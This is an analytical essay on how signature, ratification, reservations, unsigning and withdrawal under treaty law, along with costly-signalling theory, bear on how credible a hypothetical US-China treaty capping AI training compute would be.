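# Signature Without Ratification and the Credibility of AI Commitments Between Rivals

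## Signing, ratifying, reserving and withdrawing: the steps by which a state is bound

A state usually joins a treaty in two stages. Its representative signs the text, and later, often after a vote in the legislature, the state ratifies it. Decades can pass between the two, and some signatories never ratify. A rival that signs an AI safety agreement but does not ratify it has promised very little in law. It must not defeat the agreement's central aim while it decides whether to ratify, but it has not promised to keep the agreement's terms or ever to ratify.

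Most of the rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a conference of 110 states finished in 1969 and which took effect in January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). The United States signed it in April 1970 but had still not ratified it half a century later. President Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in November 1971 with a State Department report that described it as already the recognised guide to treaty law (U.S. Senate, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1971). In *International Law and Agreements*, a survey for the US Congress, the legislative attorney Stephen Mulligan (2023) writes that American courts and presidents mostly follow the convention anyway, as customary law. He also cites a witness who told senators in 2016 that the Senate, unlike the executive, disagrees with the convention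 on important points.

### An invented treaty: the compute cap

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody on their territory may train an AI model with more than 10^28 arithmetic operations. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and the number of operations, known as compute, roughly measures the scale of the effort. Each government will list its big data centres and admit the other's inspectors. The treaty requires ratification, takes effect on the day the two governments exchange ratification documents, and allows either to leave on six months' notice.

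Both governments may prefer a world where both keep the cap to one where neither does, but each fears being the only one to keep it. If the United States holds its developers under the cap while Chinese developers train above it, it loses ground in a technology with military and commercial uses, and may not regain it. China faces the same risk if it keeps the cap and the United States does not. Each side's willingness to hold back therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. The other's legal position is evidence of that, but imperfect evidence, because a state can keep a cap it never ratified or ratify one and still hide a training run.

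### Negotiation and signature

While two countries negotiate a treaty capping AI training runs, neither is bound by the cap. Once they agree on the wording, they adopt the text and sign or initial it, which fixes the wording so that neither can later change it alone. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a few procedural clauses, such as those on how the treaty takes effect, apply from adoption, but the cap does not.

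The effect of a signature depends on what the negotiators chose. A signature alone binds a state under Article 12 if the text provides for this or the negotiators agreed to it. Under Article 14, the state must also ratify if the text requires it or if its representative signed subject to ratification. The compute cap requires ratification, so an American developer could start a run above the ceiling the day after signing without putting the United States in breach of the cap. It is harder to say whether the United States would be in breach of its interim obligation under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification.

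### Ratification in Washington

The president can ratify a treaty only if the Senate consents, though people often say that the Senate itself ratifies treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the procedure starts when the president submits the text and the Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty with or without a recommendation, or do nothing. If it reports the treaty, the full Senate can take up a resolution of ratification, which passes only if two-thirds of the senators present and voting agree. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block the resolution.

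Senators can attach conditions to their consent by simple majority. Under established practice the president cannot ratify without accepting them, and conditions that change American obligations also need the other country's agreement. A simple majority afraid to vote the compute cap down could instead attach conditions that Beijing would refuse.

A treaty that lacks the votes tends to stay in the Senate. Ordinary bills die when a two-year Congress ends, but treaties carry over to the next one. If the committee had reported a treaty but the full Senate never finished with it, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. Postponing a treaty indefinitely, which disposes of it for good, also takes a two-thirds vote. The Senate can instead return a treaty to the president or leave it pending. A Chinese official who sees the compute cap sitting in committee therefore learns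 little from that alone about whether the United States will ratify it. The Genocide Convention was adopted in 1948, and the United States ratified it in 1988.

Congress may also need to pass a statute after the Senate votes, because some treaty provisions have no force in American courts until it does. The compute cap would bind the US government, but the companies that train models are private. A prohibition that courts could apply to those companies might well need a majority in both houses as well as the two-thirds vote in the Senate.

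### Ratification in Beijing

China's procedure rests on its 1990 law on the procedure of the conclusion of treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes in Chinese and English. The State Council, China's central government, approves the Chinese draft before anyone signs, and the negotiators must bring the draft back if bargaining changes it in a major way. After signature, the foreign ministry sends the treaty to the State Council again, which refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. The Standing Committee decides on ratification. The president then ratifies the treaty in line with that decision, and the foreign ministry exchanges documents with the other side.

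The 1990 law requires ratification only for political treaties, such as treaties of peace or friendship; agreements on borders, extradition and judicial assistance; agreements that conflict with Chinese law; agreements that the parties have agreed to ratify; and a residual class. The compute cap qualifies because its text requires ratification. Lesser agreements need the State Council's approval, or just an entry in its records. No change to the statute seems imminent. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists dozens of laws to write or revise, but not the treaty law.

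Chinese regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The 2023 Foreign Relations Law, in a translation from China Briefing (2023), gives decisions on foreign affairs to a "central leading agency" and leaves the legislature the power to approve and abolish treaties.

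The American president generally negotiates a treaty without consulting the Senate and faces the hardest vote after signing, whereas much of the political decision in China probably comes before signing. A Chinese signature should therefore be a better guide to ratification than an American one, though I would not rely on it heavily. The 1990 law sets no deadline for the State Council to refer a signed treaty or for the Standing Committee to decide, so a treaty can wait in China too. Outsiders can at least count likely votes in the Senate, but they have no comparable way to gauge opinion in the Central Committee.

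### Reservations and declarations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provision for itself. The United States might ratify the compute cap with a reservation exempting models trained for its armed forces. In a treaty between two countries, a reservation amounts to a new offer, which China could accept or refuse.

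An interpretative declaration only states how a government understands a term. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, defined it in a 2011 guide, excerpted by the organisation Right to Education, as a statement that purports to specify or clarify a treaty's meaning or scope. China might declare, for example, that "training run" does not include later adjustments to a finished model. But under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a statement that in fact reduces an obligation is a reservation, "however phrased or named". The US Senate usually calls an interpretation an "understanding" and uses "declaration" for a statement of a view on policy.

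### Entry into force

Suppose China completes its ratification procedure in June while the treaty is still in the Senate committee. The ceiling on training runs then binds neither country, because the United States has no instrument of ratification to exchange for China's. China's consent creates a separate interim obligation, but it does not require China to keep its developers under 10^28 operations.

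A treaty among many states can work differently, and worse for a government worried about a rival. If twenty countries signed the same cap and the treaty took effect after ten ratifications, the first ten to ratify would be bound from then on, even if their chief rival was not among them. That rival would owe nothing under the treaty until it consented to be bound.

The two governments could also agree to apply the cap provisionally while they wait. Unless they agreed otherwise, either could end the arrangement by notifying the other that it did not intend to become a party. The United States has done this with its maritime boundary treaty with Cuba, which went to the Senate in 1978. The executive branch has kept applying it through a series of two-year agreements, as Mulligan describes.

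Once the two countries exchange documents, both are parties to the treaty. Article 26 obliges them to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. If Congress never passed the statute needed to restrain American developers, and one of them trained above the ceiling, the United States would still have broken its promise to China. Article 60 allows one side to suspend or end the treaty if the other commits a material breach. China could then train as it liked, which gives it some protection against being the only one to hold back, provided it finds out about the breach in time.

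### Withdrawal

A notice of withdrawal is a formal message that a state intends to leave a treaty. The state remains bound until the notice period ends. If Washington gave notice on 1 January, it would have to hold its developers under the ceiling until July, although the ceiling would not stop them from buying chips and preparing a larger training run for the day it lapsed. If the treaty had no exit clause, Article 56 would allow withdrawal only if the parties had meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right, and it would require at least twelve months' notice.

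Leaving a treaty is much easier for the United States than joining one. The Constitution does not specify how to end a treaty. Presidents and Congress shared the decision in the nineteenth century, but presidents came to act alone during the twentieth. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department asserted that only the president can decide to withdraw, and that Congress cannot even require advance notice. That opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, and some scholars think it overstates the president's power. Even so, a government relying on the compute cap has to consider that a president could end the treaty alone, even though it took 67 senators to approve it.

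China's 1990 law has no such gap. Withdrawal follows the same procedure as conclusion, so the Standing Committee must also decide on withdrawal from any treaty it approved. It is unclear how much this would hinder a leadership that had already decided to withdraw.

### American routes around the two-thirds vote

Most US international agreements do not require the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution sets for treaties. Treaties in this constitutional sense account for under 7 per cent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which are equally binding on the United States under international law and which international lawyers also call treaties.

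In a congressional-executive agreement, Congress authorises the president by ordinary legislation, before or after the negotiation. That takes a majority in each house. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form, and so did the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, a five-year stopgap on US and Soviet nuclear weapons. Under a sole executive agreement the president relies on the office's own constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. (Presidents also make agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, which would not help with a compute cap unless a suitable treaty existed.)

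It is unclear whether a president could conclude the compute cap alone. Arms control agreements have mostly gone through the Senate, and a 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with legislation. It is debatable whether a ceiling on commercial model training limits "armaments". The State Department's criteria for choosing a route include how far a commitment affects the nation as a whole, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers, all of which point towards involving Congress. No court has said which subjects require a treaty. American courts might not give effect to a sole executive agreement if Congress opposed it and the president's authority over the subject was unclear.

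China would have some protection against a dispute of this kind. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape its consent by arguing that it broke its own rules on making treaties, unless the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. But a president can both make and end a sole executive agreement alone. The president's power to end a congressional-executive agreement is less settled. Congress can write limits on withdrawal into the authorising statute, and the Justice Department argued in 2018 that without such limits the president is free to withdraw.

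### Political commitments

Governments can also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents, instead of signing the compute cap, issue a joint statement that neither country will train models above 10^28 operations. No legislature votes on it and nobody ratifies it. If one side trains a larger model, the other can protest, retaliate or drop its own restraint, but it cannot claim a breach of treaty. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 countries signed in 1975 during Cold War détente, were non-binding commitments on borders, human rights and other matters. Such promises can carry moral and political weight, but a president can abandon them without anyone's approval.

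A document is legally binding if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties, regardless of its title, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. Diplomats often call a document a "declaration" to show that they do not intend to be bound, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Even a spoken promise by a foreign minister can bind a state if that was the intention. The Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, so a safety pledge among AI companies is not a treaty under it, whatever they call it.

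## What a signature forbids before ratification

Until a signatory ratifies a treaty, Article 18 obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but lawyers disagree about which acts would breach this obligation. The signatory can end the obligation at any time by making clear that it will not become a party.

Article 18 also covers states that have consented to be bound by a treaty that is not yet in force. In the twenty-country version of the compute cap, a country that ratified early would owe the duty until the tenth ratification, provided this was not "unduly delayed". Such states can still back out, as Malaysia did in May 2019 when it withdrew its ratification of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, about a month before the ratification would have taken effect (Gragl and Fitzmaurice 2019, *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*).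 The article sets no time limit for signatories. The United States signed the UN convention on women's rights in 1980 and has still not ratified it.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "defeat". Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, notes that the convention uses the word nowhere else and gives no criteria for it. She adds that no court or tribunal has ever found a breach of Article 18. Lawyers therefore rely on stock examples. In one from 1935, a state signs a promise not to fortify part of its frontier, then builds the fortifications before ratifying. In another, a state gives a third country the land it had agreed to cede to its treaty partner.

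### Why the duty may bind the United States anyway

Because the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, Article 18 can bind it only as customary law, the rules that states follow generally and consistently because they believe the law requires it. In 1971 the State Department told President Nixon that the rule in Article 18 was widely recognised as custom, and Secretary of State Colin Powell reaffirmed that view in 2001. The law professor Curtis Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, collects these statements but doubts that the matter is settled, citing several standard works that call the rule's customary status uncertain or controversial. J.L. Brierly, the first of four lawyers who led the drafting of the convention for the UN's International Law Commission, thought that even a modest version of the duty was moral rather than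 legal. Rydberg treats Article 18 as custom that binds every state except those that have persistently objected to it.

For a treaty with China the doubt probably matters little. American officials have affirmed the rule for decades, and they would find it awkward to tell Beijing that it did not apply to them. (Could the American signature on the Vienna Convention itself oblige the United States not to violate Article 18, since doing so would defeat the convention's purpose? Bradley raises the puzzle and answers no.)

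### Acts that make the treaty impossible or pointless

The oldest test is whether an act impairs later performance. Researchers at Harvard proposed in 1935 that good faith might sometimes require a signatory to avoid making performance impossible or more difficult. Bradley defends a narrow version, under which Article 18 rules out only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. On this reading, a state that signs a treaty against the death penalty and goes on executing prisoners does not breach Article 18, because it can stop on the day it ratifies. Destroying objects that a signed treaty requires the state to return would be a breach, because the state could no longer comply.

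The text partly supports this reading. Article 18 does not require signatories to comply with the treaty, and a separate article lets states apply a treaty provisionally if they want its terms to take effect early. If signature already required compliance, ratification would add very little.

Bradley also has a constitutional reason. An American president can sign a treaty without the Senate, so a broad duty on signatories would let the president take on obligations that the Constitution allows only with a two-thirds Senate vote. Presidents can conclude some agreements alone, but Bradley argues that this power is much narrower than the treaty power. As commander-in-chief, a president might be able to promise not to test or use certain weapons, but could not promise to abolish the death penalty. By the same reasoning, a president could probably commit military laboratories to the compute cap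 by signing it, but might not be able to commit private AI companies.

This is an American argument for reading an international rule narrowly, and China has no obvious reason to accept it. The drafting history is better evidence because any government can appeal to it.

Some lawyers read the duty much more broadly. Bradley quotes the scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, who hold that a treaty's core obligations bind a state once it signs. American officials have sometimes come close to this view, notably over nuclear testing. Rydberg denies that breaking a core term automatically defeats a treaty's purpose, but she accepts that some such violations could be severe enough to do so.

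### Bad faith and manifest intent

Hersch Lauterpacht, who took over the drafting after Brierly, described the duty in 1953 as a ban on acts in bad faith, "deliberately aimed at depriving the other party" of the benefits it legitimately expected. Under this test, the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the state did it. A rival would find the test hard to apply because it would need to know what the other side's officials were thinking.

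Klabbers (2001), in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, finds all the existing tests inadequate. He argues that the duty grew out of treaties that resemble contracts, where each side gives something to get something. If a state sells the land it had promised to its partner, the partner has nothing left to gain from the deal. Treaties that set general norms work differently. A government that signs a ban on arbitrary detention and keeps detaining people arbitrarily has not defeated the treaty, Klabbers argues, and has if anything shown why the world needs it. He likewise concludes that, on the usual reading of Article 18, a state that signs a disarmament convention and keeps buying the weapons it will ban has done nothing unlawful.

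Klabbers thinks this is a poor result and proposes a test of "manifest intent", which is meant to be more objective than a test of bad faith. A state fails the test if its conduct shows an intention to undermine the treaty, so nobody has to prove what its officials privately wanted. The test could cover the weapons purchases, though people could still disagree about what a given purchase shows.

Gragl and Fitzmaurice share the worry about general norms. They call Article 18 one of the most opaque provisions of the Vienna Convention, and note that it leaves unclear both what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. The article seems to focus on treaties between two states, but they think limiting it to those would go against the drafters' intent. Bradley cites a member of the drafting commission who recalled in 1965 that it had been thinking "mainly" of two-state treaties. Both accounts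 can be right, since the drafters could have had mostly two-state treaties in mind without excluding others.

The compute cap is an easier case in this dispute. Its two parties each agree to hold back because the other does, which is close to the exchange of promises the duty was designed for. A convention on safe AI training open to every country would be more like the ban on arbitrary detention, and it would be harder to hold its signatories to any obligation before ratification.

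### The tests applied to the compute cap

Suppose the United States and China have signed the compute cap but neither has ratified it, and one of them then does something the other dislikes. The table shows the most likely result under each test.

| Act before ratification | Impossible or pointless | Bad faith | Manifest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model above the cap | Usually lawful; perhaps a breach if the run is far above the cap | Breach if the aim was to rob the rival of the treaty's benefit | Breach if the size and timing of the run show that aim |
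| Builds larger data centres | Lawful | Breach only with proof of a plan to defeat the cap | Lawful if the centres have a plausible other use |
| Refuses an inspector | Lawful | Lawful, unless the refusal is part of a plan to defeat the cap | Lawful on its own |

The training run is the hardest case. If an American government laboratory trained a model with 10^29 operations, ten times the cap, a month after signing, the United States could still keep to the cap after ratification, but the model would still exist when the treaty took effect. China would then be promising not to attempt a run that its rival had already finished, and the cap would lock in an American lead. This resembles one of Bradley's examples, in which a state signs a treaty to cut arsenals by a percentage and then secretly builds up its forces before ratifying. He considers that example less certain than the case of the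 destroyed objects, though possibly a breach. A run only slightly above the cap would be much harder to compare to the arsenal example.

Under the bad-faith test, the outcome would depend on the laboratory's reasons. A memo urging staff to finish before the cap took effect would be strong evidence, but China would have to obtain it. The accusation would be weaker if the laboratory had scheduled the run a year before the signing. Under the manifest-intent test, China could argue from the size and date of the run, if it could learn them.

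All this assumes that the government itself trains the model. Article 18 binds states, so if a private company did the same training run on its own account, China would first have to show that the United States itself had done something wrong. On the narrow readings, a signatory has no clear duty to stop its companies before ratification. This gap is large because private companies do much of the largest-scale training.

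Building data centres is easier to justify, because they can also run finished models for customers and the treaty limits training runs, not buildings. A rival might still worry more about data centres than about a single training run, because a country with enough spare capacity could exceed the cap soon after abandoning the treaty.

An inspector has no right of access until the treaty enters into force, and a government that turns one away in March can still admit one in September. The refusal would be a breach only under the broad view that core terms bind from signature, and only if inspection counts as a core term. Destroying the chip-purchase records that inspectors would later need to check a list of data centres is more serious because it can't be undone, so even the narrow test might forbid it.

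### Unsigning

Article 18 does not specify how a signatory must make clear that it will not become a party. At the Vienna conference's first session in 1968, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way was to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Critics replied that this would leave Article 18 with nothing to forbid. Rydberg concludes that the state must announce its intention publicly and with some formality, preferably in a note to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records. Russia ended its duty under START II, a 1993 nuclear arms treaty with the United States, with a public statement from its foreign ministry in June 2002.

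The best-known case is the Rome Statute. President Clinton had the United States sign it on 31 December 2000, shortly before he left office. He saw "significant flaws" in it but thought signing would give the United States influence over the new court. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state in the Bush administration, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". People soon called this "unsigning", although the signature remained.

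The move may have had a legal purpose, though Human Rights Watch (2002) called it an empty gesture that would not stop the court. The administration was planning agreements in which other countries would promise not to hand Americans over to the court, and some lawyers thought these would defeat the statute's object and purpose. Rydberg writes that the United States breached Article 18 by seeking such agreements before it unsigned. Bradley writes that they were still being planned when the letter went out, which would weaken that charge considerably. He also suspects that exaggerated claims about what a signature required helped push the administration to unsign. If so, a broader duty could lead states to abandon their signatures sooner.

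*Another ICC unsigning* (2008), a post on an international law blog, recorded that Israel repudiated its own signature soon after the Bolton letter and Sudan followed in August 2008, both in nearly the same words as the letter. The Trump administration used the formula again for the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2019. A government may also be able to reverse such a repudiation. Opinio Juris' *U.S. Affirms that It Adheres to Rome Statute Signatory Obligations* (2013) said that remarks by Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, orally negated the Bolton letter, and urged the government to put this in writing. The Senate had no vote on any of the U.S. steps.

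Bradley defends the 2002 letter as candid, since it told other countries where the United States stood. Swaine (2003), in *Unsigning*, accepts this defence but sees a wider problem. The interim obligation is supposed to make signatures more reliable, yet a signatory can leave without the delay that withdrawal clauses impose on states that have ratified. Swaine proposes narrowing this "exit gap", which he argues would destabilise treaties among many states even if courts made the interim obligation effective.

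A party to the compute cap would have to give its rival six months' notice before leaving, but a signatory owes none. The United States could write to Beijing on Monday that it would not ratify, and a government laboratory could start a run of 10^29 operations on Tuesday without breaching Article 18. The United States could even have built the data centre for that run while still a signatory. In law, an American signature gives China at most a warning before the United States openly sets out to defeat the treaty.

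## When a signature tells a rival something: the theory of costly signals

A signature that forbids very little in law can still be evidence of what a government intends, if a government planning to comply is more likely to sign than one planning to cheat. If Chinese leaders think that an American government would sign the compute cap just as readily in either case, its signature gives them no reason to change their minds about its intentions. They would learn more from a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because an insincere government would lose too much by copying it.

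### Two types of government

Suppose the US government is one of two types. The sincere type intends to keep the cap, while the insincere type intends to let a laboratory train above it once China has restrained its own developers. The government knows its own type, but China does not. Both types want China to think they are sincere, because China will then restrain its developers.

Let B be what a government gains if China believes it, and C the cost of the act that is supposed to convince China. The act separates the two types if

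- B > C for the sincere type, so that it goes ahead, and
- B < C for the insincere type, so that it does not.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a government, whether or not it is sincere. Signing costs either type 1, so both sign and China learns nothing. Early inspections of data centres might cost a sincere government 4 in lost secrecy but an insincere one 15, because the inspectors would probably find its preparations, so only the sincere type would agree to them. A gesture that cost both types 12 would not help, because neither would make it. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for education, which can distinguish able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to complete.

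The types can differ in benefit as well as cost. An insincere government that fools China gets both Chinese restraint and a head start. If together these are worth 20 to it, early inspections at a cost of 15 no longer deter it.

### What China should believe afterwards

Few acts separate the types perfectly, so China has to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a government is sincere after it has done something:

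P(sincere | act) = P(sincere) × P(act | sincere) ÷ [P(sincere) × P(act | sincere) + P(insincere) × P(act | insincere)]

If China initially sees a 50% chance that the United States is sincere, and both sincere and insincere governments always sign, an American signature leaves China's estimate at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If 80% of sincere governments complete ratification but only 20% of insincere ones do, an American ratification should raise the estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

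These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that China's final estimate depends on the ratio between them, here four to one, and on its starting estimate. If China had begun at 10%, the same ratification would have raised its estimate only to about 31%.

Whether 80% is enough depends on the stakes. If holding back alone would hurt China three times as much as mutual restraint would help it, China should hold back only when it puts the chance of American compliance above 75%. If China started at 50%, an American ratification would raise its estimate above that threshold, but a signature would not.

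### Four ways to make a signal costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their word more believable. They can tie their hands, by making a promise that carries a penalty only if they break it, or sink costs, by spending something up front that they can't get back. Tying hands can change what a government will later want to do, whereas a pure sunk cost only reveals what it already wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to institutions, which can work as commitments or as signals.

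The idea of tying hands owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make a threat of nuclear war believable. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and instead make flexible commitments that they can leave. Reiter's evidence is about military commitments, mostly from the Cold War, but a compute cap that either side can leave on six months' notice fits the description fairly well.

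Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A state incurs reducible costs at once but can offset them by keeping its word. For instance, a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters will lose fewer people if it does fight.

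CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The table pairs each with an example from that paper. The last column gives the results of an experiment by Quek.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | AI example from CSET | Credibility (0–6) at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
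| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, with the cost offset if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Some of these measures would distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones better than others. An insincere government might well build testing facilities anyway, because it wants its own models to work. Chip accounting is more promising because it would make training runs harder to hide, which would burden a cheat more than an honest government.

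Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read that country X had threatened war over territory and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Low costs raised credibility only when they were reducible. Under the other three mechanisms, a low-cost signal did no better than a costless one. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, because the scores for costless signals run from 3.11 to 4.45 even though the mechanisms don't differ when the cost is zero. The wording alone must have affected the ratings considerably.

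### Asking the Senate as a signal

A president who asks for the Senate's consent risks delay, changes to the text and defeat. Setear argues in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* that presidents accept these risks to send other nations a costly and credible signal of commitment. On this view, ratification is useful to a rival partly because it is difficult. Setear also holds that no law constrains the president's choice of route for an agreement. That seems too strong for arms control, given the 1961 statute on limiting armaments.

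Setear's argument works only if an insincere president finds going through the Senate less worthwhile than a sincere one does. This is plausible if the insincere president expects to abandon the cap within a year or so, because months of Senate time and many political favours would then bring very little benefit. It is less plausible if a year of Chinese restraint would be enough to win the race.

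Some presidents must also concede more than others to win the Senate's consent, for reasons unrelated to sincerity. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, model a president who knows whether the foreign adversary will comply with an arms treaty, while most senators do not. A very dovish president would like to cut military spending even if the adversary cheats, so senators learn little from that president's support for the treaty. The president therefore needs an endorsement from a better-informed and more hawkish senator, and can win one with concessions elsewhere, usually more defence spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators still give weight to the endorsement when they know about the concessions, as long as the endorser is hawkish enough.

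Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear arms treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had no trouble getting theirs ratified. Barack Obama, a Democrat, won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II before a series of crises made the concessions needed for ratification too great.

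This complicates matters for a rival, because doves, who may be the most sincere about arms control, have to make more concessions to win ratification. A president with a reputation for softness towards China might have to concede a great deal to get the compute cap ratified, while a hawk who privately meant to drop it could concede little. The concessions might also worry Beijing. If the president won over the last few senators by promising a large programme of military AI that stayed just under the ceiling, China would face a better-armed rival even with the treaty ratified.

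A missing ratification is therefore weak evidence against a president who faces a hostile Senate. In the earlier example, 80% of sincere governments and 20% of insincere ones ratified, so China should cut its estimate that the government is sincere from 50% to 20% if it sees no ratification. If the Senate also blocks three treaties in four, whatever the president's intentions, only 20% of sincere governments and 5% of insincere ones ratify. Ratification still raises China's estimate to 80%, because the ratio is still four to one, but its absence lowers the estimate only to about 46%.

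But China wants to know what the United States will do, which depends only partly on the president's sincerity. Senators who refused to approve the cap may also refuse to pass the law needed to enforce it against private companies. The Senate's failure to act can therefore be fairly good evidence of how likely the United States is to comply, even if it is poor evidence of the president's sincerity.

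### Do voters punish leaders who break their word?

Much of a ratified treaty's value as a way of tying hands depends on audience costs, the political punishment a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. These costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect punishment tend to avoid the situations that would provoke it, so researchers have turned to survey experiments.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reported the first direct evidence of such costs. Americans read about a foreign country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. In the other, the president stayed out from the start. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The design leaves some doubt about why, because people who dislike military threats might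 have objected to the threat itself rather than to the failure to carry it out.

*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) deals more directly with treaties. About 3,500 people recruited online read that a European firm was undercutting an American maker of metal brackets and that the president had decided to restrict imports. Some also read that the restrictions would violate trade agreements with Europe, which would sue at the World Trade Organization. Approval of the president was 68.8% among people who saw no argument against the restrictions, 58.0% among those who read about the agreements, and 67.5% among those who read an argument about job losses in the construction industry.

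The effect was uneven. Among people with no opinion on free trade, approval fell from 73.5% to 59.5%. It fell from 57.6% to 52.4% among supporters of free trade and from 95.2% to 88.9% among opponents, but neither of these changes was statistically significant. In the version published in 2014, Chaudoin concluded that voters' existing preferences limit how far audience costs can influence policymakers. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The fall among people with no opinion also just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it was not clearly larger than the fall produced by a vague argument that the restrictions would have bad consequences.

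A follow-up survey is more worrying for the compute cap. Chaudoin first asked some respondents about unemployment and about jobs lost to cheap foreign labour. Reminding them of the trade agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among everyone else. A president who wanted to break the compute cap would presumably tell voters that China was about to overtake them, and might lose just as little approval.

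Voters may also not know that a promise exists. Kreps and colleagues cite a poll from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

Audience costs can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed the usual design by surveying people in the rival country. In October 2025 they told 1,404 Americans that a Country A wanted the United States to close a military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then backed down, and in others the leader made no threat. They asked the respondents whether Country A's own people would approve of their leader.

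The Americans expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. They expected nearly the same drop in a dictatorship (30.0 points) as in a democracy (27.1), and the difference was not significant. A threat also raised their estimate of the chance of an attack by similar amounts for both kinds of government. If these perceptions carry over to treaties, Americans could see a public promise as binding China's leaders about as much as it would bind American leaders in a similar position.

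That condition may well not hold. The people surveyed were ordinary Americans, not officials weighing intelligence reports, and they were judging threats. The historical record is also less encouraging. Takei and colleagues note evidence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an example that audience-cost theorists often use. Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs mattered much in any of them.

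### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most of this theory grew out of the study of threats, where a government wants its rival to think it more willing to fight than it may be. A government that signs the compute cap instead wants its rival to think its aims are harmless. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why reassurance is harder.

The first is growing power. As a state grows stronger, its threats become more believable because it is better able to fight, but its promises of restraint become less believable because it may stop behaving well once others can no longer punish it. China might observe ten years of American restraint and still wonder how much of it was due to fear of China.

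Reassurance also tends to have a downside for honest governments, whereas a resolved state can often make a threat with no downside as long as it means what it says. The usual ways of reassuring a rival, such as giving up weapons or letting in inspectors, leave even a well-meaning state more exposed. Some sincere governments will therefore refuse to take these steps, so an insincere government that also refuses will not stand out.

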